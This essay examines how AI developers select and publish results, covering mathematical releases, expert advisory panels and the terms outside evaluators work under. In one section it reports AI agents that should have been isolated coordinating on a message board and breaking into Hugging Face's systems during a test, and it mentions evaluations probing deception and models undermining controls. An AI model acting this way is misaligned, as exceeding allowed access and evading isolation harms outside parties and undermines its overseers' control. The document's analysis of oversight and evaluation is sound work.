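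A developer can avoid these arguments by letting outsiders choose the problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions from their own research, and OpenAI had no say in how hard the questions were.

The criterion of safety to publish leaves the developer the most discretion, because only people who have seen the withheld result can judge whether it is dangerous, and everyone else has to trust them. OpenAI's mathematics releases don't test this criterion, since OpenAI held back the Yang–Mills proof over doubt about its correctness.

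### Epoch AI's rules for open problems

Epoch AI also has to judge importance and difficulty for FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems, but it does so when choosing them. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) assigns each to one of four levels of notability.

The lowest level, "Moderately Interesting", requires a problem that is at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. The highest, "Breakthrough", is for results that the median mathematician would want to know about even outside their own field. When several levels seem plausible, the board leans towards a lower one.

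Two mathematicians could easily disagree about what the median mathematician would want to know. Such disagreement matters less here than in OpenAI's releases, because the board grades problems before Epoch tests models on them. A model's success therefore can't raise a problem's grade. Epoch also can't quietly drop the problems that models fail, because it runs each model four times on every problem and keeps unsolved problems in the collection. Epoch doesn't state in its rules whether anyone had tried a model on a problem before proposing it, so some selection could still occur at that stage.

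Epoch accepts only problems whose solutions a computer program can check. This skews the selection towards questions that ask for a specific object or algorithm, and Epoch acknowledges that AI may be especially good at these. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution, so not every failure by a model reflects a lack of skill.

Epoch also cannot control what developers do privately. It sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection launched in July 2026. A developer with those programs can make as many attempts as it likes and announce only the successes.

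### What makes a criterion informative

The developer should write the criterion before it sees any results, because even a precise criterion can mislead if it is chosen afterwards. Suppose a developer's list includes three problems that have been open for more than 50 years, and its model solves those three but fails most of the others. The developer could then truthfully announce that the model had solved every problem on the list that had been open for more than 50 years. This is similar to what medical researchers call outcome switching in clinical trials.

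Two people who apply a selection rule separately should choose the same results. The rule should cover every attempt, including those the developer later calls practice runs. In a post that thezvi quotes, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Those problems may also have gone a decade without progress, so the stated criterion can't explain why OpenAI left them out. The ten published problems differed because the model had solved them.

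A good selection rule sometimes excludes a result worth publishing, such as a major theorem that is hard to formalize. Developers can still publish the result if they record the exception and the reason for it. They should also publish how many results failed the rule and why.

Suppose a developer gives its model 20 open problems and asks two employees, Ana and Ben, to choose the "significant advances". Ana cares most about famous problems and Ben about certainty, so they may choose different results. The developer could instead follow a precise rule and publish every complete solution that has a Lean proof, if the problem appeared in print at least ten years before the test.

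| Outcome | Number of problems | Ana publishes | Ben publishes | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older problem, solved with a Lean proof | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Newer problem, solved with a Lean proof | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Solved without a Lean proof | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial progress | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose Ana's release contains eight of the 20 results, Ben's contains seven, and only three appear in both. Eight results appear in neither release, so Ana and Ben agree on 11 of the 20, or 55%. If they had chosen the same numbers of results at random, they would have agreed on 53% on average (0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65). The instruction to choose significant advances has hardly constrained their choices, even though both followed it honestly. Under the precise rule, both would publish the same six results.

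The precise rule still gives a poor picture of the model. The release contains six solved problems and no failures. If the developer adds only that the model tried 20 problems, readers may infer a success rate of 30%, when the model solved 12, or 60%. Readers also need to know that the model solved six more problems outside the rule, made partial progress on two and failed on six.

The rule explains why those six results are in the release, but it guarantees nothing about the other 14. Outsiders can't check those counts, or whether the developer left out a seventh qualifying result, unless they can inspect the full list.

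## What does expert judgement add, and who chooses the experts?

A computer can check whether a problem is ten years old and has a Lean proof, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether the theorem matters. Companies therefore bring in experts and tell the public that they were involved. Their involvement can mean choosing which results go into a release, verifying that a result is correct, judging how important it is, or advising the company on how to publish it.

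| Job | What the company can truthfully claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing results | Outsiders picked these results from the full set | Whether the results are correct |
| Verifying results | These people checked the result and found no error | Whether it matters, and how often the model failed |
| Judging importance | These people consider the result important | Whether it is correct or typical |
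| Advising on release | The company asked for advice and followed the parts it can list | Everything about the results themselves |

One person can do several of these jobs. A journal referee usually checks a paper and says whether the journal should publish it. But a company that has hired experts for one job can't claim the benefits of another. In its October 2026 release, for example, OpenAI consulted mathematicians about publication but chose the results itself.

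### Nine mathematicians and one proof

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 had unusually clear expert backing. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and signed a companion paper, so OpenAI could say that named specialists had verified the result, and anyone who later found a mistake would know whom to ask.

According to Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, OpenAI said its proof was the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". Checking the proof supports the word "solved". Specialists can also judge whether the problem is important enough to be called "prominent" and "central". But "autonomously" describes how OpenAI ran the model, which nobody can verify from a finished proof. Readers who see nine signatures may easily assume that the signatories endorsed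 the whole claim.

This kind of checking also takes a lot of expert time. If each of the 372 families of results in the October release needed nine readers, OpenAI would have to find people for 3,348 reviews, many of them in narrow specialisms. Even two readers per family would mean 744 reviews. Companies can produce proofs much faster than experts can review them, so they will be tempted to present a small panel's review as if it covered results that nobody has checked.

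The Clay Mathematics Institute has to verify the Navier–Stokes proof before it can award its prize, and Mediafax notes that the institute's rules make this process deliberately long. The institute also has its own money and reputation to protect, so it has a reason to be careful that an expert chosen by OpenAI might not have.

### How OpenAI's advisory board became an independent group

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, grew out of the Fields Medal winners' open letter in September. OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Melanie Wood of Harvard University said that the mathematicians declined and organised independently. She said they didn't want "any special relationship with OpenAI"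 and wanted to be able to give any company the same advice.

AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same events more gently, stating that the mathematicians created an independent group "in agreement with OpenAI" and invited others to join. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have accepted the refusal and agreed to work with the new group. But both accounts differ from press reports that OpenAI formed the group, such as Rai's *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (2026).

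Wood's eight fellow members are Edward Witten, Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Nikhil Srivastava, François Charles and Camillo De Lellis. All nine are prominent researchers at leading universities or institutes, and Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal. Several had already criticised the industry, so the panel was probably not chosen for being friendly to it. Hairer signed the open letter. Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, in which more than 150 mathematicians warned governments in June not to "believe the hype". Wood had criticised the lack of credit to earlier work in OpenAI's unit-distance proof.

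AGMAI's members accept no payment for the work. The Institute for Advanced Study, where De Lellis and Witten are based, hosts the group and helps with computing, legal questions and communications. The group publishes its recommendations but says that it has no decision-making power at any company and that each company remains responsible for its own actions.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as guiding the "review and communication" of new results. According to Rai, the company's terms were that the group would review results, help assess their significance and advise on how to distribute them. The group's own statement of purpose is narrower, mentioning advice on presenting and releasing results but not reviewing them or assessing their significance. The difference matters because a reader of OpenAI's version could reasonably assume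 that the panel had examined the mathematics.

OpenAI's terms also let members offer unsolicited advice and comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics, but excluded advice on how fast it should advance its internal research. The group came close to that subject anyway when it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, so it was free enough to say something OpenAI didn't want to hear.

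### Hairer's reasons for joining, and the sceptics

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that only the group's nine members take part in its conversations. He said they had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public or whose advice they could seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He also conceded that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore their advice, and that it would be naive to think companies won't try to use whatever the group says for publicity.

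He joined mainly because he thought refusing would be worse. Mathematicians had complained about how companies published results, and they could hardly keep complaining if they wouldn't answer when a company asked how to do better. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. The letter he had signed called on AI companies to address the problems urgently, and he felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to them.

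Jerome Buzzi, replying under Hairer's post, doubted that OpenAI's problem was a lack of advice. He argued that if the company had cared about academic standards, it could easily have hired mathematicians to help it meet them. He suggested that mathematicians should instead organise themselves and work out what the new tools mean for them. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite* raised the possibility that OpenAI's group of mathematicians would become a public-relations shield.

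Buzzi is probably right that OpenAI didn't need nine eminent mathematicians to learn that papers should cite earlier work. But hired advisers would have given their advice in private. Because AGMAI published its recommendations, outsiders could compare them with the October release and see, for instance, that OpenAI hadn't named the model. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics made a similar comparison and accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central position on testing (AHM, 2026).

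The accusation is only partly fair. OpenAI followed some of the recommendations and had not promised to follow all of them. But AHM had identified a real weakness of advisory panels. A company gains some credibility just by consulting one, and it keeps that credibility with most readers even if it rejects the advice it likes least, because few of them will read the recommendations.

### How advice turned into confirmation

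OpenAI said only that the group's recommendations had informed the October release, The Indian Express reported. Engadget wrote that OpenAI said it had followed the guidelines, which it described as covering the model's name and the prompts, among other things. In the same article, Engadget noted that OpenAI hadn't released its prompts and described the results as "confirmed" by OpenAI's new advisory group.

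According to Mediafax, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results and that the mathematical community still had to examine them. The group also issued a statement on the evening of the release, quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, calling publication the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion.

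The timeline also makes the confirmation implausible. Fifteen days passed between the group's announcement and the release. Even if members had received every manuscript on the first day, each would have had to check about 41 families of results, unpaid and alongside a regular job.

Still, the mistake is easy to understand. The panel was eminent, OpenAI had talked about "review", and most journalists can't assess the proofs themselves. The group may also have contributed. According to International Business Times, it said that the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. If the group said "solutions" rather than "claimed solutions", a hurried reader could take the sentence as a verdict. The same article reported that the group hadn't endorsed the findings, so a careful journalist could get this right.

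Companies could prevent most of this confusion by putting a statement from the panel at the top of the announcement, such as "We advised on how to publish these results and have not checked them." The panel should write the statement because it knows what it did and has less reason than the company to be vague.

A panel can also assess whether a company followed its advice, but AGMAI seems to have declined that role. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية*, a news article in Arabic, reports that the group left the mathematical community to judge how far OpenAI had complied. This keeps the group from becoming OpenAI's inspector, but it also leaves no one in particular responsible for publishing an assessment.

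### How often do experts agree?

A verdict from experts is worth less if other equally qualified experts would have reached a different one. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, has twice tested whether its own reviewers would reach different verdicts.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees decided on, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. If each committee had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 64. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

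NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow organisers had 882 papers reviewed twice, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review process. The organisers also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

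Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected ones. The reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. If that holds for AI-generated results, a panel should be more useful for rejecting weak results than for naming the ten greatest advances, which is the judgement a company most wants for its announcement.

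These experiments don't apply directly to mathematical proofs. A conference reviewer weighs novelty, clarity and importance together, and two people can weigh them differently without either being wrong. When mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is correct, they can usually settle it by checking the disputed step. The two reviewers of OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, for example, disagreed about how much revision it needed, but neither confirmed an error in the main result.

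Experts also disagree when they grade AI output in other fields. In *GDPval* (2025), a study by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without being told which ones an AI system had produced. Two professionals judging the same comparison agreed about 71% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. When a company quotes a single expert's preference, another expert might therefore well have chosen differently.

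### Picking the favourable reviewers

When honest experts disagree, a company may be able to get the verdict it wants. Suppose 30% of qualified specialists would call a result a major advance, and the company wants three of them to say so. Its chance of getting three endorsements with no visible dissent depends on how it finds the reviewers and what it publishes.

| Procedure | Chance that readers see three endorsements and no dissent |
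|---|---|
| Draw three specialists at random and publish every verdict | 2.7% |
| Ask ten at random and quote only favourable ones | 62% |
| Choose three who are known to be enthusiastic | Almost 100% |

The first figure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3. The second is the chance that at least three of ten specialists are favourable if each decides independently. In every row the endorsements are sincere, and the company doesn't have to pay or pressure anyone. Selecting favourable specialists creates the same problem as publishing the best of several test runs.

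A company can choose its experts without convening a formal panel. In late May 2026, OpenAI posted a video in which Terence Tao praised its products' potential to support research. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* reports that Michael Harris of Columbia University called Tao "a very generous person" but objected to companies repeatedly turning to him as if he spoke for mathematics. Tao's opinion is worth hearing, and nothing suggests that he tailored it for OpenAI. But viewers can't tell from a video of one person how many equally distinguished mathematicians disagree with him.

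Random assignment prevents a company from choosing sympathetic reviewers, but somebody outside the company should draw up the pool of qualified people, since the company could fill it with admirers. The pool also has to be specialised enough, because "a random mathematician" would usually be the wrong reviewer. Kevin Buzzard thought most of the manuscripts he looked at weren't relevant to him, even within number theory, his own field.

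Random assignment doesn't stop a company from withholding the verdicts it dislikes, so the company should publish all of them. It should also list the people who declined or never finished, because a reviewer who finds a paper unconvincing may stop replying. Names aren't essential, so a table with one anonymous verdict per row would be enough. Junior researchers might also speak more frankly if a powerful company couldn't identify them.

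Panels that issue a joint statement also need to let members publish their dissent. "The panel considers this a major advance" could describe a vote of nine to none or five to four. AGMAI gave some idea of the disagreement over its own recommendations when it wrote that "a clear plurality" of its survey respondents supported them. A plurality is the largest group, which can be less than half. Publishing totals for each question would be more precise and wouldn't reveal anyone's answers.

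Assigning reviewers at random achieves little in very small fields. Perhaps only six people in the world can judge a proof quickly, and the model may have built on the work of two of them. Those two know the argument best, but they may gain from praising a result that relies on their theorems, or resent it for giving them too little credit. It is better to ask all six and publish each verdict with the reviewer's connection to the result.

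### When is a panel independent?

Readers can judge a panel's independence by asking who appointed the experts, who pays them, whether they can see the results the company didn't select, and whether they may publish what they find.

AGMAI largely meets the condition on appointment. OpenAI approached some of the first members, and those people invited the rest, so the company influenced the initial membership but didn't control who joined. A panel chosen without OpenAI's involvement would be more independent, but the presence of several critics suggests that the company's early influence did little harm. By contrast, OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills manuscript to one committee of physicists before other specialists could read it.

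AGMAI is as strict about pay as a panel can be, since its members take no money from anyone for the work. But unpaid people with full-time jobs can't check hundreds of proofs, even if they can write recommendations in a week. A company could fund the checking without choosing the checkers by giving the money to an outside body. AGMAI proposes this arrangement for the money it wants companies to spend on understanding AI-generated results. It says existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money, and neither the companies nor AGMAI itself should have a say.

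Panel members who receive no fee may still have other interests. The Leiden Declaration points out that companies offer mathematicians jobs, money and computing power at a time when universities are short of funds. A panel member or their department might hope for early access to a model. Members should disclose such connections, as medical researchers do when they publish, so that readers can decide how much they matter.

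Access to unselected results is the condition these cases meet least well. AGMAI's published terms give it no right to see the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve or the solutions that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. How much this matters depends on what the experts are asked to do. The nine mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof could decide whether it was correct without seeing other attempts, and an adviser can recommend publishing the number of failures without knowing it. But experts who see only the published results can't tell whether those results are typical, even if they are independent in every other respect. They would need the full list of results to choose which ones to publish or to confirm that the company followed its selection rule.

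The unit-distance checkers published their work under their own names, and AGMAI publishes its advice, so both could speak publicly. Hairer's exception for confidentiality could become important if a panel gets more access. Experts who see an unpublished proof have to keep it secret for a while, since a leak could let someone else claim it. That duty shouldn't cover how many problems the model tried, how many it failed, or whether a panel member objected to the release, because the experts best placed to notice a misleading selection would then be forbidden to mention it.

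## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

An outside evaluator runs its own tests, so it can find things the company would not have chosen to publish. But it needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and companies attach terms to that permission. No law requires developers to give outside evaluators access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

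### How the terms shape a report

In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning that users don't normally see. METR said at the top of its post that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

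Terms like these can change what the public learns even if every sentence in the report is true. An evaluator with access only to the final version of a model can honestly report finding no sabotage, even if an earlier version misbehaved inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions couldn't have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development.

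The time evaluators are given also matters. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one run out of 200 and an evaluator can do 25 runs a day, the evaluator has a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in four days and a 92% chance in 20 days. Most evaluators given four days could truthfully report "We did not observe this behaviour", but that would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

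METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. It has disclosed that this free use and its need for access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties could lead an evaluator to choose a less awkward question or a gentler headline, even if everything it publishes is true. Evaluators without such ties are hard to find, because people with the necessary expertise have usually worked with the companies or their staff.

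A company's rights over the draft affect the published record most directly. A right to redact lets the company remove evidence from a report, and a right of approval can let it block the whole report. Suppose ten evaluators test a model, four find a serious problem, and the company blocks two of those four reports. Readers see eight reports, of which two, or 25%, describe a serious problem, although 40% of the evaluators found one. The company may never need to use its veto, because an evaluator who knows the legal department will read the draft may leave out a paragraph in advance.

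### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Readers can allow for such terms only if they know about them. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model that December. OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

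Epoch credited OpenAI in an updated version of its paper at that time, but many of the mathematicians who had written the problems still didn't know. After one contributor's complaint became public in January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

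Readers judged OpenAI's score without knowing that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Some of the mathematicians might also have declined to take part if they had known. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and the score may have been sound.

Epoch still has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, but this relationship is public. OpenAI bought the checking programs for Epoch's newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch also runs its own tests on that collection under published rules, so readers don't have to rely on what a buyer announces.

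### Audit cards and the AEF-1 standard

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card", a structured account of the conditions behind it. The card covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how the company or another body chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The proposal draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts.

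Seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored came from outside evaluators. Three were by METR, one by Apollo Research, and three by the UK AI Security Institute, two of them jointly with the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All seven scored 0 out of 2 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. METR's report on o1 and the two joint government reports scored 1 on access and resources, and the other four scored 0.

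These scores measure disclosure rather than independence, so an evaluator that admitted a conflict of interest could score higher than one that had no conflict and didn't say so. The zeros for the two government institutes matter less in one respect, because taxpayers fund the institutes. But both test unreleased models through voluntary arrangements, so they also need the companies' cooperation, and readers have good reason to want to know the terms.

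AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio's disclosure shows how it helps, because anyone can compare the four days with the recommended 20. A company can still refuse the recommended conditions, leaving the evaluator to choose between a rushed evaluation and none.

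Evaluators sometimes have their own reasons to withhold details. UK AISI describes a Canadian government proposal for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as data on chemical weapons.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

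OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. The report states these limits openly, but someone who reads only a news summary could easily assume that METR had also judged whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

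Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The investigators took no fee but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

Showing a company a draft can make the published version more accurate and complete. OpenAI had originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back for two more after their first private report raised questions about how it had put the data together. After their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. On this last visit, they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word the agents used often, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it meant a stage in a project.

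If the three investigators had read the transcripts themselves during their six days on site, each would have had to read about 72 extremely long ones a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote at most 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers to protect its intellectual property. In response to its comments, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

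Readers can't see what those edits changed. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows how a company can influence a report without ordering anyone to delete a finding.

Two conditions made the redactions less damaging. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators also put a statement at the top of the report saying that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement. If a company insisted on hiding something important, METR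 would have to change the statement or leave it out, and readers who knew the practice would notice. Those readers would still depend on METR's judgement of what is important.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's. OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's investigation, but the investigators hadn't seen it beforehand and checking its claims was outside their scope. Because the two appeared together, readers could still think METR had confirmed OpenAI's version.

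The Decoder reports that METR has since called for much broader access in such cases, so that independent investigators can run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. METR couldn't establish how often agents had behaved this way during training, because OpenAI had excluded the earlier incidents.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

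Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR notes that Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. The promise of employee-like access doesn't settle what Accenture may publish, because employees see a great deal of confidential information and usually can't publish any of it.

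OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an assessment.

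Transluce and Apollo Research have disclosed their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them. The table compares their publication terms with those of METR's two earlier projects.

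| Project | OpenAI's control over the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Reviews and approves the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR, Hugging Face | Can redact any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether important redactions remain unexplained |
| Transluce, pilot | Can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
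| Apollo Research, pilot | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

The ban on results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term in the table. Transluce will test at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. If the internal model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, the public report would contain only the reassuring results. According to OpenAI, an internal-only research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, so under Transluce's terms METR couldn't have published its central findings about that model. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will learn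 about a problem even if the public doesn't.

Under a different restriction, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, and Apollo can't find records that show this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not that it concerned a monitoring system. The rule does protect OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or an office rumour published.

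OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

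OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", so the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The pilot still gives outside evaluators much more access than they usually get, and OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may find that promise hard to enforce, since OpenAI can still cite security or intellectual property as grounds for withholding data, and Apollo can't inspect data it doesn't receive.

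### Why developers review drafts, and who should have the last word

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarises the main criticism of these programmes. An evaluator may see everything and learn a lot, but the public has evidence only if the evaluator can publish enough for others to judge the conclusion. If the evaluator publishes only "We examined the training data and found no cause for concern", readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which may be an improvement, but they still can't check the claim.

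Developers have good reasons to see a draft first. They know their systems better than outside evaluators do and can correct mistakes. They also need to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay for software, often with a 90-day limit so that the company can't hold up the report indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed.

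These reasons all justify letting the company read and comment on the report, and some justify redacting particular details, but none requires a general right to approve it. A company could list its factual objections and requested redactions, and an independent third party could settle disputes about security. The evaluator would decide everything else, including the headline and the tone. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly fits this arrangement. Transluce keeps editorial control and can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so it is not an independent third party.

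Developers might gain from giving up some control over what evaluators publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and build confidence in them. A favourable report is more convincing if readers know that the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one. The main risk is that companies will stop inviting evaluators after a damaging report, as the METR investigators worried. Companies are free to do this as long as evaluations are voluntary.

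A fixed publication schedule would make it harder to suppress a report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce and Apollo Research have announced what they plan to assess and publish, so outsiders will notice if a report never appears. If an evaluator works under a secret agreement, its report could be suppressed without outsiders knowing it existed.

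## When may results be withheld, and what must be published by law?

Even an evaluator free to publish everything would withhold some details, because a full account of a dangerous test can itself be dangerous. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* as guidance for the international network of government testing bodies. The department tells evaluators to publish as much as they can by default, but to withhold three kinds of material.

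The department wants evaluators to protect test material that contains hazardous knowledge, such as questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It also wants them to protect what they learn by attacking a model, since publishing a jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards, would give attackers instructions. A third category is questions that a later model could train on. Developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so the department thinks testers have to hold back a large share of a test set. Hidden questions also help testers detect this kind of training, since a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them before.

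Legislators accept further grounds for withholding information. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets AI developers redact trade secrets, details that would weaken their cybersecurity, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an early version of the state's law, also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers.

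Trade secrecy is the easiest of these grounds to stretch. New York's early version defined a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't know it and could profit from it. A company could argue that a poor safety score fits this definition, since a rival could use the score to win customers. A court might well reject the argument, but the company can redact the score and defend the redaction only if somebody sues.

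Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada notes that the details evaluators can't safely publish are typically part of the test's design. Protecting those details seldom justifies hiding the test's existence or its results.

### What a publisher can report without the details

The Canadian guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the full findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes and other outside organisations.

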